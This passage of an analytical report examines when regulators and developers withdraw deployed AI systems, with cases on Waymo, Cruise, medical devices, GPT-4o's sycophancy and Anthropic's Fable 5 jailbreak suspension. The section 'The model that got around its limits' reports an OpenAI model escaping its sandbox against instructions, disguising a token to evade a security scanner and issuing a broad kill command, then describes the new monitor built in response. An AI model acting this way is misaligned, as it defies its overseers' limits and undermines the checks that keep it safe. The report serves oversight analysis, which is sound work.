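Under the 2019 regulation, the existence of safer products is not a ground for deciding that a product presents a serious risk. This protects a mediocre product from removal merely because better ones are on sale. The regulation has no similar rule to protect a hazardous product whose replacement would be worse.

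Article 26 could produce the sharpest conflict. An employer that suspects its AI hiring system of discriminating against older applicants would probably have to suspend it and give the work back to its managers, even if the managers used to discriminate more. The employer may never have measured how much the managers discriminated, and the article does not require it to. But applicants would be poorly protected if an employer could keep a discriminatory system by claiming that its own staff were worse.

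Robotaxis fall largely outside these rules, because separate EU law on vehicle approval covers them.

### Waymo's year on the freeway

In November 2025, Waymo became the first company in the United States to offer the public driverless freeway rides, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*.

The following spring, Waymo's cars began to drive into roadworks. CBS News reported that in April and May the software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, according to *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a news story reposted online by Freedom Bunker. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS that his car sped up among construction signs, lights and police, and that he thought he and his fiancée were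 going to die.

Waymo paused its freeway rides and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. A recall under American vehicle-safety law, unlike one under the EU's AI Act, can be any remedy for a safety defect, including a software update, and the cars may stay on the road throughout. Waymo said in its filing that its cars may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" or may have failed to recognise the construction zone at all.

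Freeway rides resumed with updated software, starting in Phoenix on 29 July, and lasted a little over three months. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Several officers had to block its path with their cars, and a video drew more than 3.3 million views.

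The DMV's order took effect on 11 November, six days after the first of these incidents, but became public only on 17 November, when the *San Francisco Business Times* reported it. In a statement to KQED, published in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman called the freeway service an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones with workers, vehicles and equipment present. He said these had continued after earlier restrictions and corrective actions in response to the May incidents. The statement contains no comparison with human drivers.

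Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. On 19 November, it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. The second followed a collision at such an intersection. Waymo had finished the update for the intersections on 6 November but was still working on the remedy for closed lanes on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Freeway rides remained suspended, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

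The unfinished recall gives the DMV a second ground for action. The DMV's rules, read literally, would let it take every recalled car off surface streets too until Waymo completes the remedy. It restricted only freeway driving, which suggests it sees the fault as a problem with freeways rather than with the whole service.

### Would a comparison with human drivers have changed the order?

Waymo can cite strong safety figures against the order. The company says that over about 270 million miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 93% fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

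Fully independent checks are scarce. For *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles still tripled last year because the company put more cars on the road. The analysis supports Waymo's claim that it is improving, but it compares the company with its own past, not with human drivers.

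Waymo's cars were in 536 (94%) of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). This count cannot show that Waymo is more dangerous than its competitors, let alone human drivers, because it doesn't account for the miles each company drove or who was at fault. Waymo also does most of the autonomous driving in California. The California State Assembly describes it as the only company with a deployment permit and puts its driving in the state since 2023 at 61.5 million miles.

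A 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo comes closer to an outside comparison. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than Swiss Re's benchmark for human drivers. Insurance claims are useful evidence because they reflect who was liable. But the study is only partly independent, and it predates Waymo's public freeway service.

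Even if Waymo's 82% is exactly right, it may be weak evidence about freeways. By the end of June 2026, the public freeway service had run for only about six months. It had reached five of the company's 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Surface streets may therefore account for most of the record.

An average can hide a bad result in a small part of the driving. Over 270 million miles, Waymo's cars had 18% as many injury crashes as human drivers would have had over the same distance. Suppose a tenth of the human drivers' injury crashes would have been on freeways. Waymo's cars could then have had 7% as many injury crashes as human drivers on surface streets and 117% as many on freeways, because 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 117 = 18. They would be far safer than people overall but slightly more dangerous on freeways.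 Nothing suggests that these are the real figures, but they are consistent with the published average.

The DMV's concern was even narrower. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in construction zones would require knowing how often each enters a closure it encounters. Neither the DMV's statement nor Waymo's replies include those rates. The absence of injuries after a handful of incursions is also weak reassurance, because most cars that enter a closed lane will probably miss the workers.

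The main argument for the order is that the fault came back after a repair. Suppose the DMV was 80% sure in July that Waymo's update had fixed the problem, and that the chance of another incursion by November was 5% if the update had worked and 90% if it hadn't. One new incursion would then lower the DMV's confidence in the update to 18%. The millions of uneventful miles on city streets would hardly change this figure, because they include no freeway closures.

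In November, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into whether a 2025 update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. When the same fault has followed two remedies, an overseer has good reason to ask for stronger evidence about a third.

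The fallback is also unusual, because the order left the rest of the service running. Some passengers will switch to a human driver on the freeway, and others will take the same robotaxi by a slower route through city streets. Leaving the rest of the service running limits the harm if the DMV was mistaken, but it also makes the effect on safety hard to calculate, since city streets have more junctions and pedestrians than a freeway.

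Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher who warned that Waymo's cars keep changing, told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point for judging robotaxis, but that a company wanting to expand should be "magnitudes safer". An overseer who made the comparison would still have to decide how much safer the robotaxis must be. The DMV's rules don't settle that or which drivers to use for the comparison.

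### Cruise: a crash and an incomplete account

Cruise was operating driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023, when the DMV's rules did not yet list partial restrictions it could impose. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that August, the department informally asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

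The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It found the vehicles unsafe for public operation because a car that drives off with someone underneath it might not respond safely in other collisions with pedestrians. The crash happened under the deployment permit, but the DMV also suspended the driverless testing permit because the test cars might have the same fault.

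The DMV also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said the video Cruise showed officials on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. The officials learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October, 11 days before the suspension. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that its staff had meant to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The staff had not mentioned the dragging to the officials.

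A regulator gets much of its evidence about a driverless fleet from the company that runs it. If that company leaves out the worst part of one crash, the regulator has to give less weight to every favourable report it has received from the company, including any comparison with human drivers. By giving an incomplete account, Cruise weakened the evidence it would have needed to argue for keeping its permits.

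The type of fault also helps explain why Cruise lost all its driverless service while Waymo lost only its freeway service. A car can hit a pedestrian on any city street at any hour, so limiting where or when Cruise's cars drove would not have removed the danger. A person in the driver's seat could have prevented the dragging, and the DMV let Cruise continue testing with one.

Comparing the system with its fallback, human driving, would have been awkward in this case, because a human driver caused the first impact and fled, and nobody proposed suspending human driving. But a human driver who had just hit someone would probably check where the person was before pulling over. As with Waymo's construction zones, the system failed at something most people manage, whatever its average record.

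Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behave after a collision. The suspension was legally temporary, and the DMV had told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement. But Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A regulator can unintentionally put a young company out of business by suspending its only product.

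### China's freeze on new permits

After an outage at Baidu's robotaxi service in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, China froze new robotaxi permits. It had lifted the freeze by July.

A freeze on new permits doesn't restrict cars that already have permission to run, so it is not by itself a revocation. Those cars can keep producing evidence, which avoids some of the hot stove effect. A freeze is particularly suited to outages, because one fault in a shared system can stop all the cars that depend on it, and the disruption grows with the fleet.

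However, a company that already holds permits can keep serving passengers even if its own failure prompted the freeze, while a rival that has had no failure must wait to start. A short freeze does little harm to competition, but a long one would protect established companies from rivals whose systems might be better.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices allow a broader count than the few robotaxi cases, all of which made the news, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised hundreds of devices that use AI. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

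That percentage is a share of recalls, and 94% of the devices had none. It probably also exaggerates how early problems appear, because the FDA authorised many of these devices recently, and a device that has been on sale for ten months can only have had an early recall. The early share will fall as some of today's devices have their first recall in their fourth or fifth year.

Even so, the early recalls suggest that ordinary use exposes faults that the makers' tests missed. Lee and colleagues link the recalls to a lack of clinical testing. Most AI-enabled devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker usually doesn't have to run a trial on patients.

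The 510(k) procedure compares a new device with an older one. For a program that reads scans, a comparison with a radiologist working alone might be more useful. When a fault appears later, the FDA can order a recall if it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death, although companies carry out most recalls voluntarily. As with cars, the remedy may be a software correction that leaves the device in use.

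American device law also contains a broader test, for banning a type of device altogether. The FDA has to consider whether the device's risk is significant in relation to the public health benefit of keeping it on the market, which comes much closer to considering what patients would lose. The FDA has banned devices only a handful of times, so it rarely makes this fuller comparison and uses the simpler hazard test for its more common decisions. This arrangement makes some sense, since a ban is harder to reverse than a correction.

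### Speed, scope and the way back

The DMV's officials did not compare Waymo's or Cruise's cars with human drivers in their published reasons for acting against the two companies. The actions differed much more in speed and scope.

| Case | Trigger | Time to action | Scope | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, May 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Within two weeks | Waymo's own pause on freeways, then a software recall | Updated software; rides resumed from 29 July |
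| Waymo, November 2026 | The same fault after a repair, and an attempt to pass a police traffic break | 6 days | All driverless driving on California freeways; Waymo paused elsewhere | Evidence that the cars handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations |
| Cruise, October 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian, and the company gave an incomplete account | 22 days | All driverless driving in California | Satisfy the DMV that the cars were safe; Cruise never did |
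| China, 2026 | Baidu outage in Wuhan | Freeze imposed and lifted within four months | New robotaxi permits | Freeze lifted by July |
| AI-enabled medical devices, United States | Most often diagnostic or measurement errors | 43% of recalls within a year of authorisation | From a software correction to removal | Company corrects the device, unless it removes it for good |

Six days is too short to estimate a loss rate, but the DMV did not need one to decide that a known fault had returned. Such evidence can reasonably support a narrow order. Cruise's suspension was much broader, and the 22 days before it gave the DMV time to obtain the full video. Without that video, the DMV might have acted on the wrong account of the crash.

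The DMV has not published how many construction closures Waymo must handle correctly before it can return. Suppose the old software entered one closure in 500. By the Poisson reasoning applied earlier to road deaths, the new software would have to handle about 1,500 closures without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it does better. Waymo can collect this evidence with specialists behind the wheel, so nobody has to ride in an unsupervised car during the testing.

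Doing better than the old software is a lower standard than matching human drivers, who are the fallback. If human drivers enter one in every 50,000 closures they pass, Waymo's cars would need to pass about 150,000 without entering any to show that they are no worse. Companies usually cite human drivers in their own defence, and that may be justified over all their miles. In construction zones, the same comparison could keep Waymo off the freeway for longer than the DMV's present rules would.

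## Agencies, companies and AI developers that withdraw their own systems

Waymo stopped its freeway rides outside California without being ordered to. An agency, company or developer can end its own use of a system without a hearing or a legal finding, and it can compare the system with the fallback in any way it likes. Few explain their reasons publicly, so outsiders can rarely tell whether they made that comparison. Researchers have mostly had to work from the events before each withdrawal.

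### From discovery to death

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, reconstructed 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, including chatbots, hiring tools, police software and programs that allocate medical care. By the time of the study, 24 campaigns had succeeded, and the algorithms targeted by the other 16 were still in use. The researchers counted a campaign as successful if at least one customer had dropped the algorithm, so some of the 24 algorithms still have users elsewhere.

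They divide a campaign into six phases, which can overlap or repeat.

1. *Discovery.* People learn that the system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh had experimented with predictive policing software for more than a year before residents heard of it.
2. *Diagnosis.* Critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal-aid groups and researchers worked with nurses, who filled out assessments so that the groups could estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect the home care of 1,200 patients.
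3. *Dissemination.* Critics take their case to a wider public. British students demonstrated against exam grades that an algorithm had helped to assign.
4. *Dialogue.* The owner answers its critics or refuses to. When a user posted that Tessa, a chatbot run by an American eating-disorder charity, had given her harmful advice, an executive accused her of lying and later retracted the accusation.
5. *Decision.* The owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or withdraws it, or a court or legislature decides instead. Epic, a hospital software company, repaired its model for predicting sepsis by changing what the model took in and what it predicted.
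6. *Death.* Use ends, but the effects continue. Most owners did not reconsider decisions the system had already made. British exam boards were an exception, and replaced the algorithm's grades with ones based on teachers' assessments.

In most of the successful campaigns, the organisation that built or used the system chose to withdraw it. Some did so within hours of learning of the harm. Court and enforcement cases took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for people on Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for care for people on low incomes, worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement.

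Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that affect whether a system goes and how quickly.

| Factor | Quicker removal | Slower removal |
|---|---|---|
| Who deals with the system | Customers use it directly | An organisation uses it on people who may not know about it |
| Stated purpose | Clear enough for critics to dispute | Vague or unpublished |
| Dependence | It stands alone, like many chatbots | Other procedures rely on it |
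| Public notice | People hear of it before launch | People hear of it after months or years of use |
| Outside access | Anyone can test it | Only the organisation's staff can run it |
| Visibility of criticism | Press coverage or viral posts | The owner settles complaints privately |
| Law | A new rule bans that type of system | Courts have to apply older laws to it |

The list includes neither the amount of harm nor the quality of the fallback. A chatbot that insults its users can be withdrawn within days while a program that wrongly cuts people's care runs for years, because the chatbot's users can post screenshots and the people who lose care may not know that a program was involved. These patterns come from selected cases and are not measured effects, and more serious harm may attract more coverage. Still, an owner who waits for public criticism will tend to act first on the most visible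 faults.

Some delays in withdrawing a system are easier to excuse because nothing is ready to replace it. When courts struck down algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials had to hurry to train human assessors because the old procedure no longer existed. The charity behind Tessa had fired its hotline staff shortly before complaints about the chatbot began, so some callers may have had nobody to turn to when it withdrew Tessa. A fallback that was good enough when a system launched can disappear within a year or two unless someone pays to keep it ready.

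### The reasons on record

Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 mentioned a suspension, closure or similar response. They removed 52 of these, either because no AI system was involved or because the owner had not really abandoned the system. Their definition of abandonment also covers projects that never launched, but owners had abandoned 77 of the remaining 91 systems (85%) after launch.

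Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who build or manage AI systems. Respondents reported 12 abandoned projects and five more that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. A case could have several causes. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is from Chappidi and Singh's text and the second is from their own summary table.

| Cause | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
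|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from users, experts or the public | 48 or 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 or 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor performance | 26 or 23 | 14 |
| Organisational changes or conflicts | 3 or 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, staff or computing power | 4 | 9 |

The discrepancies are small except for organisational causes, and they don't change the overall pattern. Ethical concerns dominate the public cases, while practical problems dominate the private ones. This is partly because most of the survey cases ended before launch, when a system has had little chance to harm anyone. A company that drops a working product because it costs too much also has no reason to announce it, so the case wouldn't appear in a database of controversies.

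The cases from public agencies are similarly mixed. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Only 31 had been in regular use. Another 18, mostly facial recognition systems, were banned or placed under a moratorium, apparently before any use. The rest ended during development or after a pilot.

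Of the 31 systems in use, 17 had faced critical press coverage and 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge. Across all 61, the most common factor was officials' doubt about whether the system did what it was designed to do, which contributed to half the decisions. An agency can reasonably doubt this even when the system is better than its fallback. A fraud detector that finds only half the fraud its supplier promised has failed by that standard, even if the staff it replaced found a quarter.

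Other objections were to the task itself rather than to errors. Johnson and colleagues point out that a more accurate surveillance system could still violate civil rights, or separate more families by helping immigration officers find people. Someone who objects to the task won't be persuaded by evidence that the system does it better than people do. In terms of *s* and *f*, the loss per use with and without the system, that person counts a successful use as a loss.

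The German state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an independent review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing program it was trying out, and used the findings in its decision to end the trial. Redden and colleagues recommend this as good practice.

### Cases that nobody records

All three studies relied mainly on news reports, public documents and people who follow the subject, which affects what they can show. Suppose that 200 deployed systems have serious faults and journalists write about 100 of them. Owners withdraw 30 of the 100 that made the news and 30 of the 100 that did not, so press coverage made no difference. A researcher who searches the news will find only the 30 withdrawals that followed coverage, and could easily conclude that the coverage caused them.

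Johnson and colleagues reduced the problem by including 16 systems that stayed in use despite a campaign against them. But these too had drawn enough attention for someone to document them. These collections will rarely include an agency that notices an error, compares its system with its caseworkers, and keeps the system because it does better, or one that quietly goes back to caseworkers and makes more errors than before.

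We therefore cannot determine from these studies how often overseers revoke deployed systems, or how often they are wrong to. The 91 abandonments make up about 4% of the incident database, but its entries are incidents and controversies rather than systems, and nobody knows how many systems ran without either. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of the automated systems that governments use, such as those Amsterdam and Helsinki keep. A register would be more useful for this purpose if it also recorded when and why a system went out of use, and what replaced it.

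Chappidi and Singh also give no separate count of systems that returned to use. They say that many of the cases they excluded were suspensions that were temporary or limited to one place. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, dropped its facial analysis and kept the rest. Even if all 52 excluded entries were returns, they would make up 36% of the 143.

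Returning a withdrawn system to use can be good if its owner has repaired the fault, because the system may then produce the later evidence that an early revocation usually prevents. It is more worrying when a supplier offers a rejected product to customers who don't know why the last one dropped it. The company that made PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the program. Johnson and colleagues cite public records showing that the company had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of them previously undisclosed.

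### Why officials may act on a single failure

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters notice losses more than gains.

An official with this motive can judge both options correctly and still choose the worse one. Suppose a benefits program makes 20 serious errors in every 1,000 claims and caseworkers make 50. Journalists report 5% of the program's errors but only 1% of the caseworkers', because a machine's mistakes are more newsworthy. The program then produces one bad story per 1,000 claims, and the caseworkers produce an average of half a story. An official who wants fewer bad stories has reason to bring back the caseworkers, even though they make 30 more serious errors per 1,000 claims.

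Withdrawing a system can bring blame too, because it looks like an admission that launching it was a mistake. Officials who want to avoid blame can therefore be expected to defend a system while few people are watching and drop it quickly once many are. Oregon's Department of Human Services fits this pattern. It had spent four years piloting a program that predicts child maltreatment. Then the Associated Press published a critical story, and a US senator immediately asked the department about racial bias. Within two weeks of the story, the department had decided to stop using the program. But officials may also have learned something new from the story, in which case they were responding to evidence. Other agencies kept benefit systems for years after the errors became public.

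One system's failure can also lower people's expectations of systems that had no part in it. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people on failures of AI in government services such as benefits and policing. People who learned that one algorithm had failed expected another algorithm to fail too. They generalized more strongly than people who learned of one person's failure and then judged another person. Longoni and colleagues traced the difference to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

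That belief is correct about copies of the same system, which share the same faults. It is much less reliable for a tax program and a hospital program from different developers. An agency head who runs several unrelated systems might withdraw one after a visible error to protect public trust in the others. An official might also withdraw a good system because another department's system failed. Longoni and colleagues measured the public's reactions, though, so it remains to be shown whether officials do either.

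It is hard to say when overseers go too far in generalising from one system's faults to another's, as facial recognition shows. The Gender Shades audit found that several companies' products were less accurate for some races and for women, and many organisations cited it when they suspended the sale or use of the technology. Some had no known failure of their own. But developers who train similar software on similar photographs are likely to produce similar faults, so an agency that waited until it had made a wrongful arrest itself would have been ignoring good evidence.

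### OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update

AI developers can withdraw a system faster than agencies can because they control every copy of a model on their servers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On 28 April it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about a day.

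OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its automated tests had looked good, and people who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block future releases, even if it could not quantify them, but it did not set conditions for bringing the withdrawn version back.

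A careful comparison between an AI system and its fallback doesn't help if the overseer measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's fallback was the previous version of its model, which it still had and which the same people had used for the same purposes until a few days earlier. This made the fallback very easy to judge, but OpenAI's comparison before the release favoured the worse model, because users' immediate approval was a poor measure of whether the answers were good for them.

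### The model that got around its limits

A year later, OpenAI suspended a model that only its own staff used. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the unnamed model, which was built to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The EU AI Act counts a developer's own use as putting a system into service, so by that definition OpenAI revoked a deployed system, though no customer lost anything.

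OpenAI described two incidents. In the first, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only on OpenAI's internal chat system, but under the contest's rules, entrants had to submit their work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the software that confined it, found one, and submitted its work on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point.

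In the second incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when it ran the program, so the scanner never processed the whole token. It stated to the user and in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

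OpenAI paused the model. Before restoring limited access, it turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and built a new monitor. The monitor follows the whole course of a task instead of checking each action separately, and it can stop the session and alert the user. OpenAI did not say how long the pause lasted, but on 20 July 2026 it wrote that the model had been back in use for several weeks.

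In the most informative test, OpenAI put the model back into a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. It reported that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. An outsider might rate one of the missed actions as more severe. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it was allowed to stop on that machine, and the command did no harm only because it timed out.

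OpenAI also reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since the model's return, but a few quiet weeks are weak evidence. If the old version had averaged one serious incident a month, three weeks without one would happen by chance about half the time. The replay is better evidence because it tests the safeguards on the situations that caused trouble, although OpenAI graded the results itself and published no figures.

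In the first incident, the model's submission contained a new training technique. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but several contestants had already seen it and used the technique in record-setting submissions of their own. OpenAI was right to treat the incident as a failure, because a model that breaks out of its confinement for a harmless purpose could do the same for a harmful one. An overseer who counted only results might have scored the incident as a success.

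### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. Three days after Fable 5's release, neither model was available.

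The US Department of Commerce and Anthropic each made part of that decision. On the evening of 12 June, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this full shutdown the "net effect" of the order. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

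The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Amazon's chief executive passed the information to officials, and a "frenzied process" followed inside the administration. Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

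According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company examined the report and found that the technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It also found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small and older Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

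This compares Fable 5 with a fallback, though the fallback is the attacker's. If a criminal who loses Fable 5 can do the same work with a model that is still on sale, withdrawing Fable 5 does not prevent that work. Anthropic had already argued on 12 June that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It believed that applying such a standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers.

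Anthropic's test is strong evidence about that one technique, but the company had an obvious interest in the result, and the results came after the order. On 12 June, officials could not rule out that a method which had exposed a few minor flaws would expose something much worse with a little more work. The possible harm was severe and perhaps irreversible, and a suspension was easy to undo, which would justify a few days of caution. The remaining two weeks are harder to justify if, as Anthropic said, it could already show on the first day that other models did the same.

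The suspension also hindered security work by cutting off Mythos 5's users, who were looking for weaknesses in important software so that its makers could fix them. The department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The return depended on fixing the specific fault and on commitments about future conduct. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model. It also agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and later models and to report malicious activity. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "reserves the right" to reimpose the controls if circumstances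 change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Even a small increase can matter, because attacks are rare. If 1 request in 10,000 came from an attacker and the filter wrongly blocked 1% of the others, it would block about 100 harmless requests for each attack it stopped. These refusals are a partial revocation that continues after the model has officially returned, and they attract much less attention than the 18-day withdrawal did.

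Reddie calls export controls a blunt tool for this purpose. The law regulates goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but Fable 5 stays on servers while people abroad send it questions, so it is unclear what exactly is being exported. The order's text banned only foreign users, but its form led to a suspension for everyone.

### What developers promise, and what their rivals do

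Developers have written much more about when they will release a model than about when they will withdraw one. Anthropic addressed withdrawal in an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Under that policy, from October 2024, Anthropic would withdraw a released model and replace it with a less capable one if it could not protect the released model adequately, even with temporary measures.

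Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect in February 2026 and was a complete rewrite built around published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge was about building models, but a company that keeps building because a rival is close behind has a similar reason to keep offering a product that its customers could replace the same day.

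The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with a high capability for causing severe harm. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI came closer to a policy on withdrawal in its account of the long-horizon model. It wrote that testing before release must go together with an ability to pause or roll back, but gave no threshold for using that ability.

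After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how little effort it takes, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion makes comparison with a fallback, in this case existing tools, part of the rule. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It could keep that promise by withdrawing the model or by adding a new filter.

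Competition affects how much harm a developer can prevent by withdrawing a model, because many of the model's users will switch to a rival's. Suppose two companies sell models with the same flaw, each model causes ten harms a month, and the users of a withdrawn model all move to the other one. The first company to withdraw would lose its customers without preventing any harm, although withdrawing both models would prevent all 20 harms a month. Each company can therefore truthfully say that acting alone would be useless, and both models stay on the market.

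The usual answer is a rule that applies to everyone, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for regulation. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that during the Fable 5 suspension the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default.

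Developers have found it easier to stop before a release than after one. In August 2026, OpenAI announced it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). In September, it shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Both decisions probably delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, but neither removed a model the public was already using.

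## Whether unpriced errors change the decision

Those delays mostly harmed OpenAI itself. Overseers more often decide about losses to other people, such as claimants, patients or pedestrians. Such an overseer could understand the evidence perfectly and still keep a bad system or revoke a good one.

An *unpriced error* is one that does not harm the person or body deciding whether to keep the system. An error is priced if it brings the overseer a bill, lost customers, the loss of a job or the public blame that officials try to avoid. Many errors are partly priced. If a company causes $100,000 of harm and settles the claim for $20,000, it has borne a fifth of the cost. Sympathy for the victims does not make an error priced, though it may well lead an overseer to act.

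### Three kinds of unpriced error

The most familiar unpriced errors are those that harm third parties. Suppose a landlord's screening program confuses an applicant with someone who has a criminal record. The applicant loses the flat, and the landlord rents it to somebody else for the same amount.

An error can also be missing from the figures managers use to judge the system. If a company rates its customer-service chatbot by the length of each conversation, a customer who gets a wrong answer and gives up counts as a quick success. The company may eventually lose the customer over the error, but nobody will connect the loss with the chatbot. Better measurement would fix this problem but not the landlord's case, because the landlord could know exactly how many applicants the program had wronged and still have no financial reason to replace it.

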